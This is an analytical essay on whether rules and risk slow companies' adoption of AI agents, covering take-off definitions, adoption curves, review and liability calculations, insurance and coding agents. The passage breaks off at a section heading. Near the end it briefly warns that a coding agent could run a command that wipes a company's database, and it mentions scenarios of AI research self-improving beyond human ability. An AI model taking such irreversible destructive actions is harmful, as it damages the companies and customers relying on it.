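# Will regulation and risk slow the commercial uptake of AI agents?

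## The prediction and what would count as slow uptake

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps with limited human direction. An AI model chooses the steps, and tools such as a web browser or a company database carry them out. Banks, insurers, online marketplaces and software companies already use agents. Many people nonetheless expect most companies to adopt agents markedly more slowly than the technology would allow, because rules restrict what agents may do and managers fear the harm they could cause. This is the slow-uptake prediction. For the same reasons, these people expect companies to adopt systems of several interacting agents even more slowly.

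Whether the prediction is right depends a good deal on how one defines "agent", "take-off" and "slow", which all have more than one meaning in current use. A company can move quickly on one measure of uptake while barely moving on another.

### Agents and systems of agents

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question at a time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a system that plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, observes the result, and repeats these steps. A coding agent fixing a bug reads the program, changes a line, runs the tests, finds that one still fails and tries something else. A program that sends a document through a fixed series of prompts is not an agent in this sense, because the outcome of one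 step cannot change which step comes next.

The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. It may also stop at set points for a person's approval, and these stops determine the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a human must approve. The same model can therefore run with very little autonomy in a hospital and a great deal in a programmer's test folder. Self-driving cars also act and receive results in a loop, as Reid and colleagues point out, so robotaxis are evidence about agents, even though most agents that companies now buy use language models and act only in software.

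Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and counts any AI system whose tools let it take actions. This definition is looser than one that requires a loop. A manager who tells a survey that their company "uses agents" may mean either definition, or an even looser one.

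A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows, for example through messages, calls from one program to another, or a file that both can read and change. If a bank gives 500 employees an agent each for drafting emails, it has 500 separate agents. If one employee's agent starts to rearrange meetings in a calendar that another's agent reads, those two form a multi-agent system, even if nobody at the bank planned one. Reid and colleagues stress this coupling because the behaviour of the whole system no longer follows from the design of each agent. The number of agents a company has is therefore a poor measure of its use of multi-agent systems.

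### Two meanings of "slow take-off"

Among AI forecasters, "take-off" means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies a take-off as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow take-off because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build and would already transform the economy.

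"Slow" here is very fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while a world economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers naturally take "slow" as a claim about calendar time, whereas Christiano's claim is about smoothness, and that a smooth take-off might well arrive sooner.

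A slow take-off also might not look slow in economic statistics, because AI starts from such a small share of the economy, as the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano himself, gives a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the economy also roughly doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. Tripling each year is therefore roughly the border between a slow and a fast take-off. The reply puts the chance of a fast take-off at 40–50%, up from 30% in 2018, with most of that probability close to the border.

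Other forecasters don't measure how much AI is used. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an estimate of take-off time, measured from when AI could readily perform 20% of tasks to when it could perform all of them. By this definition, take-off could end before most companies had bought any AI.

In business, "take-off" usually means the rise of commercial use, and the slow-uptake prediction concerns only that. Forecasters use the word differently. A slow take-off as Christiano defines it would require companies to put AI to work very quickly, because otherwise world output could not double in four years. A fast take-off could happen while companies hesitate, if developers improve their models in-house. Evidence on company uptake therefore does little by itself to settle the forecasters' dispute.

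### What can grow, and at what speed

Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is its spread through an economy as those decisions accumulate, and it may require changes in how firms work and in laws and norms, a point central to the essay *AI as Normal Technology* from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company can adopt an agent in an afternoon by buying licences, but the purchase doesn't show how much work the agent then does or how closely people supervise it.

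A count of adopters can miss much of the growth in use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the volume of text the product generated grew about sevenfold. Among companies that had already adopted it by June 2025, the volume grew nearly fourfold. About half of the total growth came from these companies, which a count of adopters would have shown as unchanged. The two measures can also rank companies differently. Larger American public companies were more likely to adopt the product but used it less per employee. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, and most of the use was ordinary chat rather than the work of agents, so the figures do not estimate agent uptake.

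Autonomy can also change separately. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions. Part of that gap may arise because people who keep using the product differ from those who stop. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. A fall in approvals is therefore a poor measure of how much supervision has fallen.

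Small changes in a survey question can produce large changes in the answer. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). TechInformed, a trade publication, reports about 10% of firms using AI on the old question and 18% on the new one. Joining the two series would show a sudden acceleration that did not happen. Even a well-worded question to a firm can miss what its staff do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds workers who use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and adopting firms whose workers do not use it in their tasks.

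### The S-curve and its limits

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. The standard formula, the logistic function, comes from population biology, where, as *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains, one parameter stands for how fast a population grows and another for how many individuals the environment can sustain. For agents, let F be the share of companies that use them at time t, L the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, t₀ the date at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and k the growth rate. Then

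F = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

and, in log-odds form,

ln( F / (L − F) ) = k (t − t₀)

The fraction in the second line is the ratio of companies that already use agents to those that eventually will but do not yet. Its logarithm rises by k every year, so the S becomes a straight line with slope k. If k is 0.7, the ratio doubles each year throughout the curve. The share itself grows at a rate of kF(1 − F/L), which is small when few companies have joined, largest at the midpoint, and small again when few are left.

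Uptake takes about 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a preprint on the effects of agents on jobs, reports a k of 0.25, or nearly 18 years, from nine yearly results of McKinsey's survey of companies, which covers AI of every kind. A figure for AI in business applications, which grew eightfold in one year, gives a k of about 2.1, or about two years. For agents, the preprint chooses a value between the two, 0.85, which gives about five years. It does not estimate that value from data on agents, and it concedes that the McKinsey series does not follow a clean S-curve. Whether agent uptake is "slow" can therefore depend almost entirely on which series is used to represent it.

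The early part of the curve also gives almost no information about the ceiling. If 2% of companies use agents today and k is 0.7, the share next year is 3.9% with a ceiling of 100% and 3.7% with a ceiling of 20%, a difference too small for any survey to detect. After five years the shares are 40% and 16%. A forecaster who fits the formula to two or three early years is therefore in effect assuming the ceiling. The ceiling may also move, and *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues for this reason that each wave of AI should have its own curve, since what companies could do with a text generator in 2023 doesn't limit what they can do with agents.

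The cause of slow uptake is just as hard to infer from the curve's shape. A ban on agents in some kind of work lowers L, a lengthy approval process for every deployment lowers k, and a permit nobody can obtain before a certain date pushes t₀ back. But a model that makes too many mistakes for the same kind of work also lowers L, and slow integration with old software also lowers k. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) builds a mathematical model of agent adoption that does not include a regulator, and in it greater reliability and a better fit with existing workflows shift the curve.

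### Three claims and their rivals

The slow-uptake prediction bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Uptake is slow. This needs repeated measurements of the number of companies, the work done or the autonomy granted, and a standard to hold them against.
- Rules and the risk of harm are the cause. This needs evidence on why companies hold back, or a comparison between places or periods that differ in their rules and in little else.
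- Rules and risk hold back systems with more autonomy or more agents the most. This needs a comparison between such systems and closely supervised single agents, preferably within the same companies.

Any of these claims could fail alone. If uptake is slow because agents cost too much, only the first claim holds. If uptake is fast overall but compliance departments confine agents to work that a person checks, the first claim is false, but the third would still hold in some form.

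The second claim has the most competing explanations. One is that the models are not reliable enough. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is repeated success. They report that language-model agents invent answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. Errors also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time.

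Cost and integration could also slow uptake. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites earlier work on computer vision which found that most possible uses were unprofitable if a company had to build the model itself. It also describes a "J-curve", in which companies lose productivity while they reorganise and gain only later. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies with larger past spending on administration, research and software were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. They report this as an association, not a cause, but it would be expected if companies need such investments before AI is of much use to them.

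Companies may also not yet know what agents are good for. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, financial services and online retail in 2026 and concluded that it was still unclear what profitable uses exist for highly autonomous, customer-facing agents.

Unreliability and risk are difficult to separate. A manager who keeps an agent away from customers because it gives one wrong answer in fifty could cite either as the reason. One way to separate them is to look at the consequences of an error. If an employee has to spend ten minutes correcting it, the obstacle is the quality of the product. If it could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or an injured customer, risk is at least part of the obstacle, and a better model would reduce both problems. Asking companies directly also helps. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the Census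 Bureau now asks firms that do not use AI why they do not, though respondents may prefer to blame a regulator rather than their own indecision.

Calling uptake "slow" also requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what uptake would have been without the rule or risk in question. The capability of the models does not provide one. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compares this with its own finding that only about 0.1% of Claude Code's working turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. It warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because one measures how long a task would take a person and the other how long the software runs. An agent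 that succeeds half the time in a test also may not be worth buying, even without regulation. The overhang is a reason to suspect that something holds use back, but it does not identify what.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates the same economy with and without insurance against AI losses, and measures the final, average and cumulative gaps in adoption. Researchers can't rerun a real economy, so the nearest substitute is to compare uses of agents that face different rules. Coding agents face few special rules, banks' agents come under rules older than the agents themselves, and robotaxis need a permit. It is hard to isolate the effect of regulation this way because legislators regulate most heavily where errors do the most damage, and a careful company would go slowly there even if no law required it.

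## How rules and the risk of harm affect a company's decision to deploy an agent

The most widely discussed case for slow uptake comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They assume that models will keep improving, but doubt that better models will quickly change how companies work, because so much has to happen between a model's release and any benefit from it.

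### Four stages, each with its own obstacles

Narayanan and Kapoor divide that process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention means new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation means the products that developers build with them. Each stage has its own obstacles, so a breakthrough at one does little to speed up the next. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, list some of these obstacles: researchers crowd around the same ideas, products are less reliable than the models' abilities suggest, users need time to learn, and organisations and laws have to change.

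For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, though no regulator was holding it back. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. A company that buys agents may go through a similar delay, and it would be a mistake to blame that delay on regulation.

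Safety concerns also limit deployment where an error can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most still use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this lag, because a complex model can fail in ways nobody thought to test for.

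One example is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In the tests, the tool therefore relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made, and this information was missing when hospitals needed a warning before diagnosis.

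The sepsis case is good evidence that hospitals should be careful, but weaker evidence that they are, because the failure emerged in hospitals already using the tool. The essay's example of the Flash Crash of 2010 has the same problem. Regulators introduced circuit breakers after this sudden fall in share prices, in which automated trading probably played a part, so a consequential use had spread before the rule was made. The list of 50 applications is better evidence that risk slows deployment, but organisations may keep regression because it is cheap and because a complex model adds little accuracy when the data set is small. Narayanan and Kapoor call their evidence "consistent with" strong safety limits and ask for more research on what causes the lag.

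They also don't see regulation as the main thing slowing adoption. They expect market forces to limit the use of AI more than rules do, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Rules such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices still enforce many of the limits. But they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks even where no rule applied. Part of the reason is that an agent improves through real use, and a company will not allow much real use while errors have serious consequences. Booking travel or answering customers is far less dangerous than driving a car, but mistakes are still serious enough to slow this learning. Much of what the agent needs to know exists only in employees' heads, so each organisation may have to repeat the process for itself.

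Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more confident in their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less confident. Their argument never depended on capabilities stalling, so only evidence on uptake can test it, not news about models. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

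### Why critics expect faster uptake

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while the personal computer reached 20% within three. But they add that PCs were expensive and that most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that the PC is the wrong comparison. It argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are more similar to generative AI, and that each took off in years rather than decades. It also argues that a survey of adults leaves out the use of models inside companies' own software, where most agents would appear.

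Companies also no longer have to install much. A developer can add an agent to an office suite or customer database that a company already pays for, and every user gets it with the next update. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this is new. In the 1990s, households waited for computers and internet access to become cheaper and gained some experience at work in the meantime, whereas a new AI capability now reaches everybody at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion slightly but makes it feel dramatically faster, because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest feature.

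Critics also expect competition to hurt companies that wait. *Data-centre slowdown*, a column in the business newspaper Mint, grants that mainstream firms are adopting AI slowly and that the capabilities they can use are modest. But Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. The column argues that if this gives a few banks much better chatbots, the others will have to follow. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that people invoke "competitive pressures" too easily, when a deployment still has to get through court cases, legal compliance and integration with old systems. Both points can be true of the same bank, because competition makes waiting riskier but doesn't shorten a compliance review.

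The most ambitious objection is that AI will speed its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that social media recommender systems still need on the order of a million lines of code around the model, much of it written by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that models now write much of that kind of code, and that Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. If models can also write the software that connects an agent to a company's old systems, one of the main obstacles to adoption shrinks as the models improve. The blogger Scott Alexander regards recursive self-improvement as a crux of the disagreement. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts that scenario, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's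 expectation that progress will need repeated exchanges between research and use.

They reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. An agent that can rewrite its own code still can't change a hospital's liability for a misdiagnosis. In a footnote, though, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

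Their other reply is that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, though that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

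These figures are a fair response to arguments based on the number of users, but they are old for a technology that changes this quickly, and they mostly describe chatbots. The ChatGPT Enterprise records described above show that intensity of use can grow quickly too. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded one large exception. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes uptake in software engineering as exceptionally rapid and notes that the sector has very few regulatory barriers. They expect people in most professions to remain accountable for results even if the technical barriers disappear, because liability law and each sector's rules already require it.

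The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but rejects their view of the dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal and concludes that its risks justify extraordinary government action. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption by companies does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a business. They oppose broad restrictions on which models developers may release, partly because these would also cut off people who use the models well. If governments imposed such restrictions, a careful company could lose access to a model because of what criminals did with it.

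### When a company lets an agent act without review

A simple calculation helps to show how large a risk must be before it changes what a company does. Suppose an agent handles refund requests and saves $10 of staff time on each one. It gets 1% of them wrong. A person can review each decision before it takes effect, which costs $4 and catches 90% of the errors. Let L be the company's average loss, in dollars, from an error that gets through, including compensation, fines and lost customers. The agent is then worth, per task,

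without review: 10 − 0.01L

with review: 10 − 4 − 0.001L = 6 − 0.001L

Review costs more than the errors it prevents until L reaches about $444, where 4 = 0.009L. Above that, the company does better to pay for review, and it keeps using the agent until L reaches $6,000, where the reviewed agent is worth nothing.

| Loss per error | Value without review | Value with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
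| $200 | $8.00 | $5.80 | Run without review |
| $1,000 | $0.00 | $5.00 | Run with review |
| $8,000 | −$70.00 | −$2.00 | Do not use the agent |

Suppose an agent saves a company s per task and makes errors at rate p, and that review costs c per task and catches a share d of the errors. The company starts to review the agent's work when the loss from an uncaught error, L, reaches c/(pd), and stops using the agent when L reaches (s − c)/(p(1 − d)).

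Now suppose a court ruling raises the loss per error from $300 to $1,000. The company had been running the agent unreviewed, at a gain of $7 per task. It now adds a reviewer and gains $5. The ruling has greatly reduced the agent's autonomy, but the company would still tell a survey that it uses agents, so anyone judging by the number of adopters would wrongly conclude that liability had no effect. That number changes only if the loss per error crosses the upper threshold or the task is worth too little to pay for a reviewer. For example, an agent that saves only $3 per task is profitable without review as long as an error costs less than $300, but it is never profitable with review. A law requiring human review of every decision would end that use.

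Better models have the opposite effect. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the thresholds rise tenfold, to about $4,400 and $60,000. A stricter rule and a better model can therefore cancel each other out, and an observer who sees no change in autonomy might conclude that neither mattered.

The company also has to know its error rate. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The difference matters here because a benchmark average is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail on one company's refunds. Suppose the company tests the agent on 200 requests and finds two errors. The error rate is 1%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The loss at which review becomes worth its cost could then be anywhere from roughly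 $125 to $3,700. A cautious company would start with review even if it suspected review was unnecessary, and would learn the error rate from the reviewers' corrections.

Review may also catch far fewer errors than the example assumes. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study of British and EU rules, warn that reviewers may stop exercising judgement and simply approve what the AI suggests. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, both thresholds move to $1,000, and review is no longer the best choice at any size of loss. Below $1,000 the company should run the agent alone, and above that it should not run it. A rule that requires a signature from an inattentive reviewer then costs $4 per task and prevents few errors. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect human approval for every action either to become a formality or to lose out to a less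 safe competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods between full review and none, such as passing only uncertain or risky cases to a person. Suppose software flags the riskiest tenth of the refund requests, and these contain 80% of the errors. Checking only those costs 40 cents per task on average and catches 72% of all errors. The agent is then worth 9.60 − 0.0028L. That is better than no review once an error costs more than about $56, and better than full review until an error costs $2,000. So between $444 and $2,000, where full review was the better choice in the simpler calculation, the company would do better to check only a tenth. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and all others discourages such methods, because a company that uses them may face the same compliance burden as one with no oversight at all.

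### Who pays for an agent's errors

The calculation counts only the company's own loss, which can be much smaller than the total harm. Suppose an error costs $1,000, of which the company pays $300 and its customers pay the rest. The company gains $7 per task without review and $5.70 with it, so it runs the agent unreviewed. Counting the customers' losses, the unreviewed agent produces no net benefit, while the reviewed agent would produce $5 per task. If the company had to pay the full $1,000, it would choose review, which would reduce the agent's autonomy but leave people better off overall. Narayanan and Kapoor explain past races to the bottom in safety, such as those in meatpacking and steamboats, in the same way. Companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and the races ended when regulation stopped them.

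A company's liability for an agent's errors is often unclear. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for a machine or a human agent usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the company took. An agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal, so its user may be unable to foresee what it will do. Knowledge of the risks is also split among firms. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the business but perhaps not the weaknesses. The firm that adapts the model for a particular purpose may be small and less technically skilled. Some risks arise only when these firms' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but recognise how each of the other firms contributes to the risk.

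Average losses also hide rare disasters. Suppose 9,999 errors in 10,000 cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $5 million. The average is about $600, enough to make review worthwhile, but most companies that use such an agent will only ever see the $100 errors. Agents' errors can also come in clusters. A faulty model update may repeat one mistake across thousands of tasks before anybody notices, and the losses from a single month might bankrupt a company that can afford the average loss.

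Companies usually insure against losses of this kind. An ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI may cover an agent's errors at no extra charge, but insurers have begun to exclude such errors. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. Separate cover for AI is also available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims against companies whose AI tools perform badly. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that this policy pays out only if the tool performs worse than first expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. It would not cover the steady 1% of errors in the refund example.

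An insurer can change a company's behaviour by excluding AI from its coverage, without any change in the law. If a general policy covered 80% of a $1,000 loss caused by an agent, the company would pay only $200 and run the agent without review. If the insurer then excluded AI, the company would pay the full $1,000 and add a reviewer.

The effect of new insurance depends on how much the company fears a large loss. If an insurer covers all errors for a premium 40% above the expected loss, an insured company starts to review the agent's work at about $317 and stops using the agent at about $4,290. A company that cares only about averages has higher thresholds without insurance, so it has no reason to buy. Without insurance, a more fearful company that counts each dollar of expected loss as two starts to review at $222 and stops using the agent at $3,000. Insurance raises both thresholds for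 this company, so it uses agents for more tasks and with less supervision. An insurer might also require review or detailed logs, in which case insurance would increase the number of adopters but reduce the agents' autonomy.

The 40% margin is a guess. Insurers can price car insurance using records of many similar accidents. Agents have a short record, and developers replace the underlying models so often that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Insurers are likely to charge more for that uncertainty, or refuse cover, until they have better data.

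### The value of waiting for a rule

The threshold calculation assumes that the company knows the rule. Often it doesn't, and then it may be better to wait, even if the project looks profitable. Suppose a company can spend 100 on rebuilding its claims department around agents. In a year the legislature will decide on a rule. If the rule is light, the project will return 180 from then on, and if it is strict, the project will return 60. The two are equally likely. Ignoring interest, the choices are worth

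deploy now: 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20, plus the first year's profit

wait for the rule: 0.5 × (180 − 100) + 0.5 × 0 = 40

Waiting is worth more because the company can drop the project if the rule is strict, and so avoids a loss of 40 half the time. But waiting also gives up the first year's profit. If that profit is more than 20, a fifth of the project's cost, the company should go ahead without waiting. It should therefore deploy an agent that drafts replies to customers and quickly pays for itself, but wait to rebuild a claims department if the new one would earn almost nothing in its first year. Uncertainty about rules should delay large projects that pay back slowly and have little effect on small ones that pay back fast.

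Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat the opportunity to invest as an option, like a financial option to buy a share. A company that invests gives up the option to wait for more information, and it should count the value of that option as part of the cost of investing. The argument applies only if the investment is at least partly irreversible, its return is uncertain and the company can postpone it.

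Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that only the possible bad news matters to the decision to wait. The same is true in the example. If the return under the light rule were 280 instead of 180, deploying now and waiting would each be worth 50 more, and the company would still need a first-year profit of 20 to deploy now. The required profit is the chance of the strict rule times the loss under it, or 40q if that chance is q. A legislator who wants companies to invest before the details are final can therefore achieve more by ruling out the harshest version of the rule than by promising a more generous light one.

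Many agent deployments are easy to reverse. A company that rents agents by the month can cancel, although it can't recover what it spent on integration and training. If the company could recover 80 of the 100 by abandoning the project under a strict rule, the required first-year profit would fall from 20 to 10. If it could recover everything, waiting would have no advantage. This is another reason to expect companies to adopt standard agents sooner than agents that require them to reorganise.

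Competition can also remove the reason to wait. If rivals move first and reduce the late return under the light rule from 180 to 140, waiting is worth only 20, and the company should deploy now if it expects any profit in the first year. The critics' point about banks and chatbots holds in markets like this, where customers who leave won't come back. It is much weaker for work that customers never see, such as reconciling invoices.

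A company might also delay for a reason unrelated to regulation. Suppose a company is certain that the rule will be light, but expects better models to cut the cost of the project from 100 to 70 within a year. Deploying now is worth 80 plus the first year's profit, and waiting is worth 110, so the company does better to wait if the first year's profit is less than 30. Fast progress in AI can therefore slow its uptake. A manager who is waiting for a cheaper agent behaves just like one who is waiting for a regulator, and a manager with both reasons may not be able to say which one caused the delay.

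### How rules can speed uptake

If uncertainty about a rule delays investment, settling the rule can bring that investment forward. It can also help companies that have already deployed agents. Suppose the company in the refund example thinks a court is equally likely to put its loss per error at $200 or $2,000. At the average loss of $1,100, its best choice is to run the agent with review, which gains $4.90 per task. If the law settles on $200, the company drops the review and gains $8 per task. If it settles on $2,000, the company keeps the review and gains $4. Settling the law therefore raises the company's expected gain from $4.90 to $6 per task, even though the court may choose the higher loss.

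Narayanan and Kapoor give two historical examples of regulation encouraging adoption. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people to trust online transactions. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones ended a period of legal uncertainty, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. But regulation created registration and pilot certificates, so these numbers would have grown even if only the same people had gone on flying. Drones may also have spread because they were getting cheaper and better.

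A clear rule also helps the people who deal with a company's agent, such as a supplier who needs to know that an agent's order is binding. Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. The model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. That puts more liability on the company using the agent, but it may make the agent more useful, because the agent saves money only if suppliers accept its orders.

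Buyers also find it hard to judge how safe a product is. If they can't tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one, they won't pay more for the reliable one, and careful developers can't recover the cost of the extra care. Independent certification to a recognised standard can solve this, as can a rule that makes the seller pay for failures. An accident at one company can also damage trust in all the others. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the threat of losing a licence helped the self-driving car industry by restraining less careful companies, and they note that public backlash is widely thought to have held back nuclear power.

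Rules that require developers to share what they know would also help. A bank that buys an agent has to estimate its error rate, and the developer may have relevant test results that it keeps confidential. With those results, the bank could start with a narrower range of possible error rates and need less time to find out whether it can safely reduce review.

But a clear rule can still be a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that classify whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because tasks within a field can differ more than the fields themselves. For example, reading text from a scanned insurance form is fairly harmless, but deciding the claim is not. Applying the same requirements to both may stop the scanning without making the decisions any safer.

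### Whether slower adoption is better

Economists who have modelled the best speed of adoption disagree. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be dangerous. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first, then faster as it learns about the danger and becomes more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, since there is more to lose. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly if they don't bear the full damage. The company in the refund example, which paid only $300 of a $1,000 loss, made the same mistake.

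Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), reaches the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns of harms. If regulators discover harms only by observing AI in real use, delaying adoption also delays the knowledge that was supposed to justify waiting. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse course after finding a problem.

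Narayanan and Kapoor's account of agents fits Gans's assumption better, because they think developers have to learn from real use. But they also expect companies to begin with less consequential tasks and to let an agent do more only after it has proved reliable, which is close to the gradual path that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. The value of early use depends on the type of harm. A company notices a wrong refund within days and can correct it and change the agent, so it learns a lot from early use with little harm done. Other harms appear only when many companies use similar agents, or when agents begin to affect one another. Companies would learn little about these from small trials, and by the time anyone noticed them, the companies might have rebuilt their work around the agents and be unable to go back quickly.

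## Coding agents: uptake where few special rules apply

In software development, a company can learn from an agent's mistakes without much harm. A programmer usually lets a coding agent work on a branch, a separate copy of the code. The agent edits files there and runs the project's tests, which check whether the software still works as it should, so many errors surface within minutes. The programmer or the agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version, and other developers can comment on it or reject it. If a fault gets through, the team can usually restore the earlier version, because version-control software records the work as a series of reversible changes called commits.

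Programmers developed these habits to catch each other's errors long before agents existed, and few other professions have an equivalent. A lawyer can't test a contract by running it, and may learn only in a dispute years later that a clause doesn't work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, describes programming as a field in which AI output is "comparatively easy to verify".

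Most programming needs no licence. Anyone may write and sell an accounting program, and a company can give an agent access to its code without asking a regulator first. Rules do cover the software in aircraft, medical devices and banks, but they mostly apply to the finished product, whoever wrote the code.

Teams can't undo every mistake a coding agent makes. The blog post *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* warns against letting an agent near Terraform, a tool that sets up and removes servers, because one wrong command could wipe out a company's database. Restoring an old version of the code doesn't bring back the data or help customers whose details have leaked. Errors cause small losses in most of a coding agent's work, but very large ones in some of a developer's tasks.

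### How much companies and developers use coding agents

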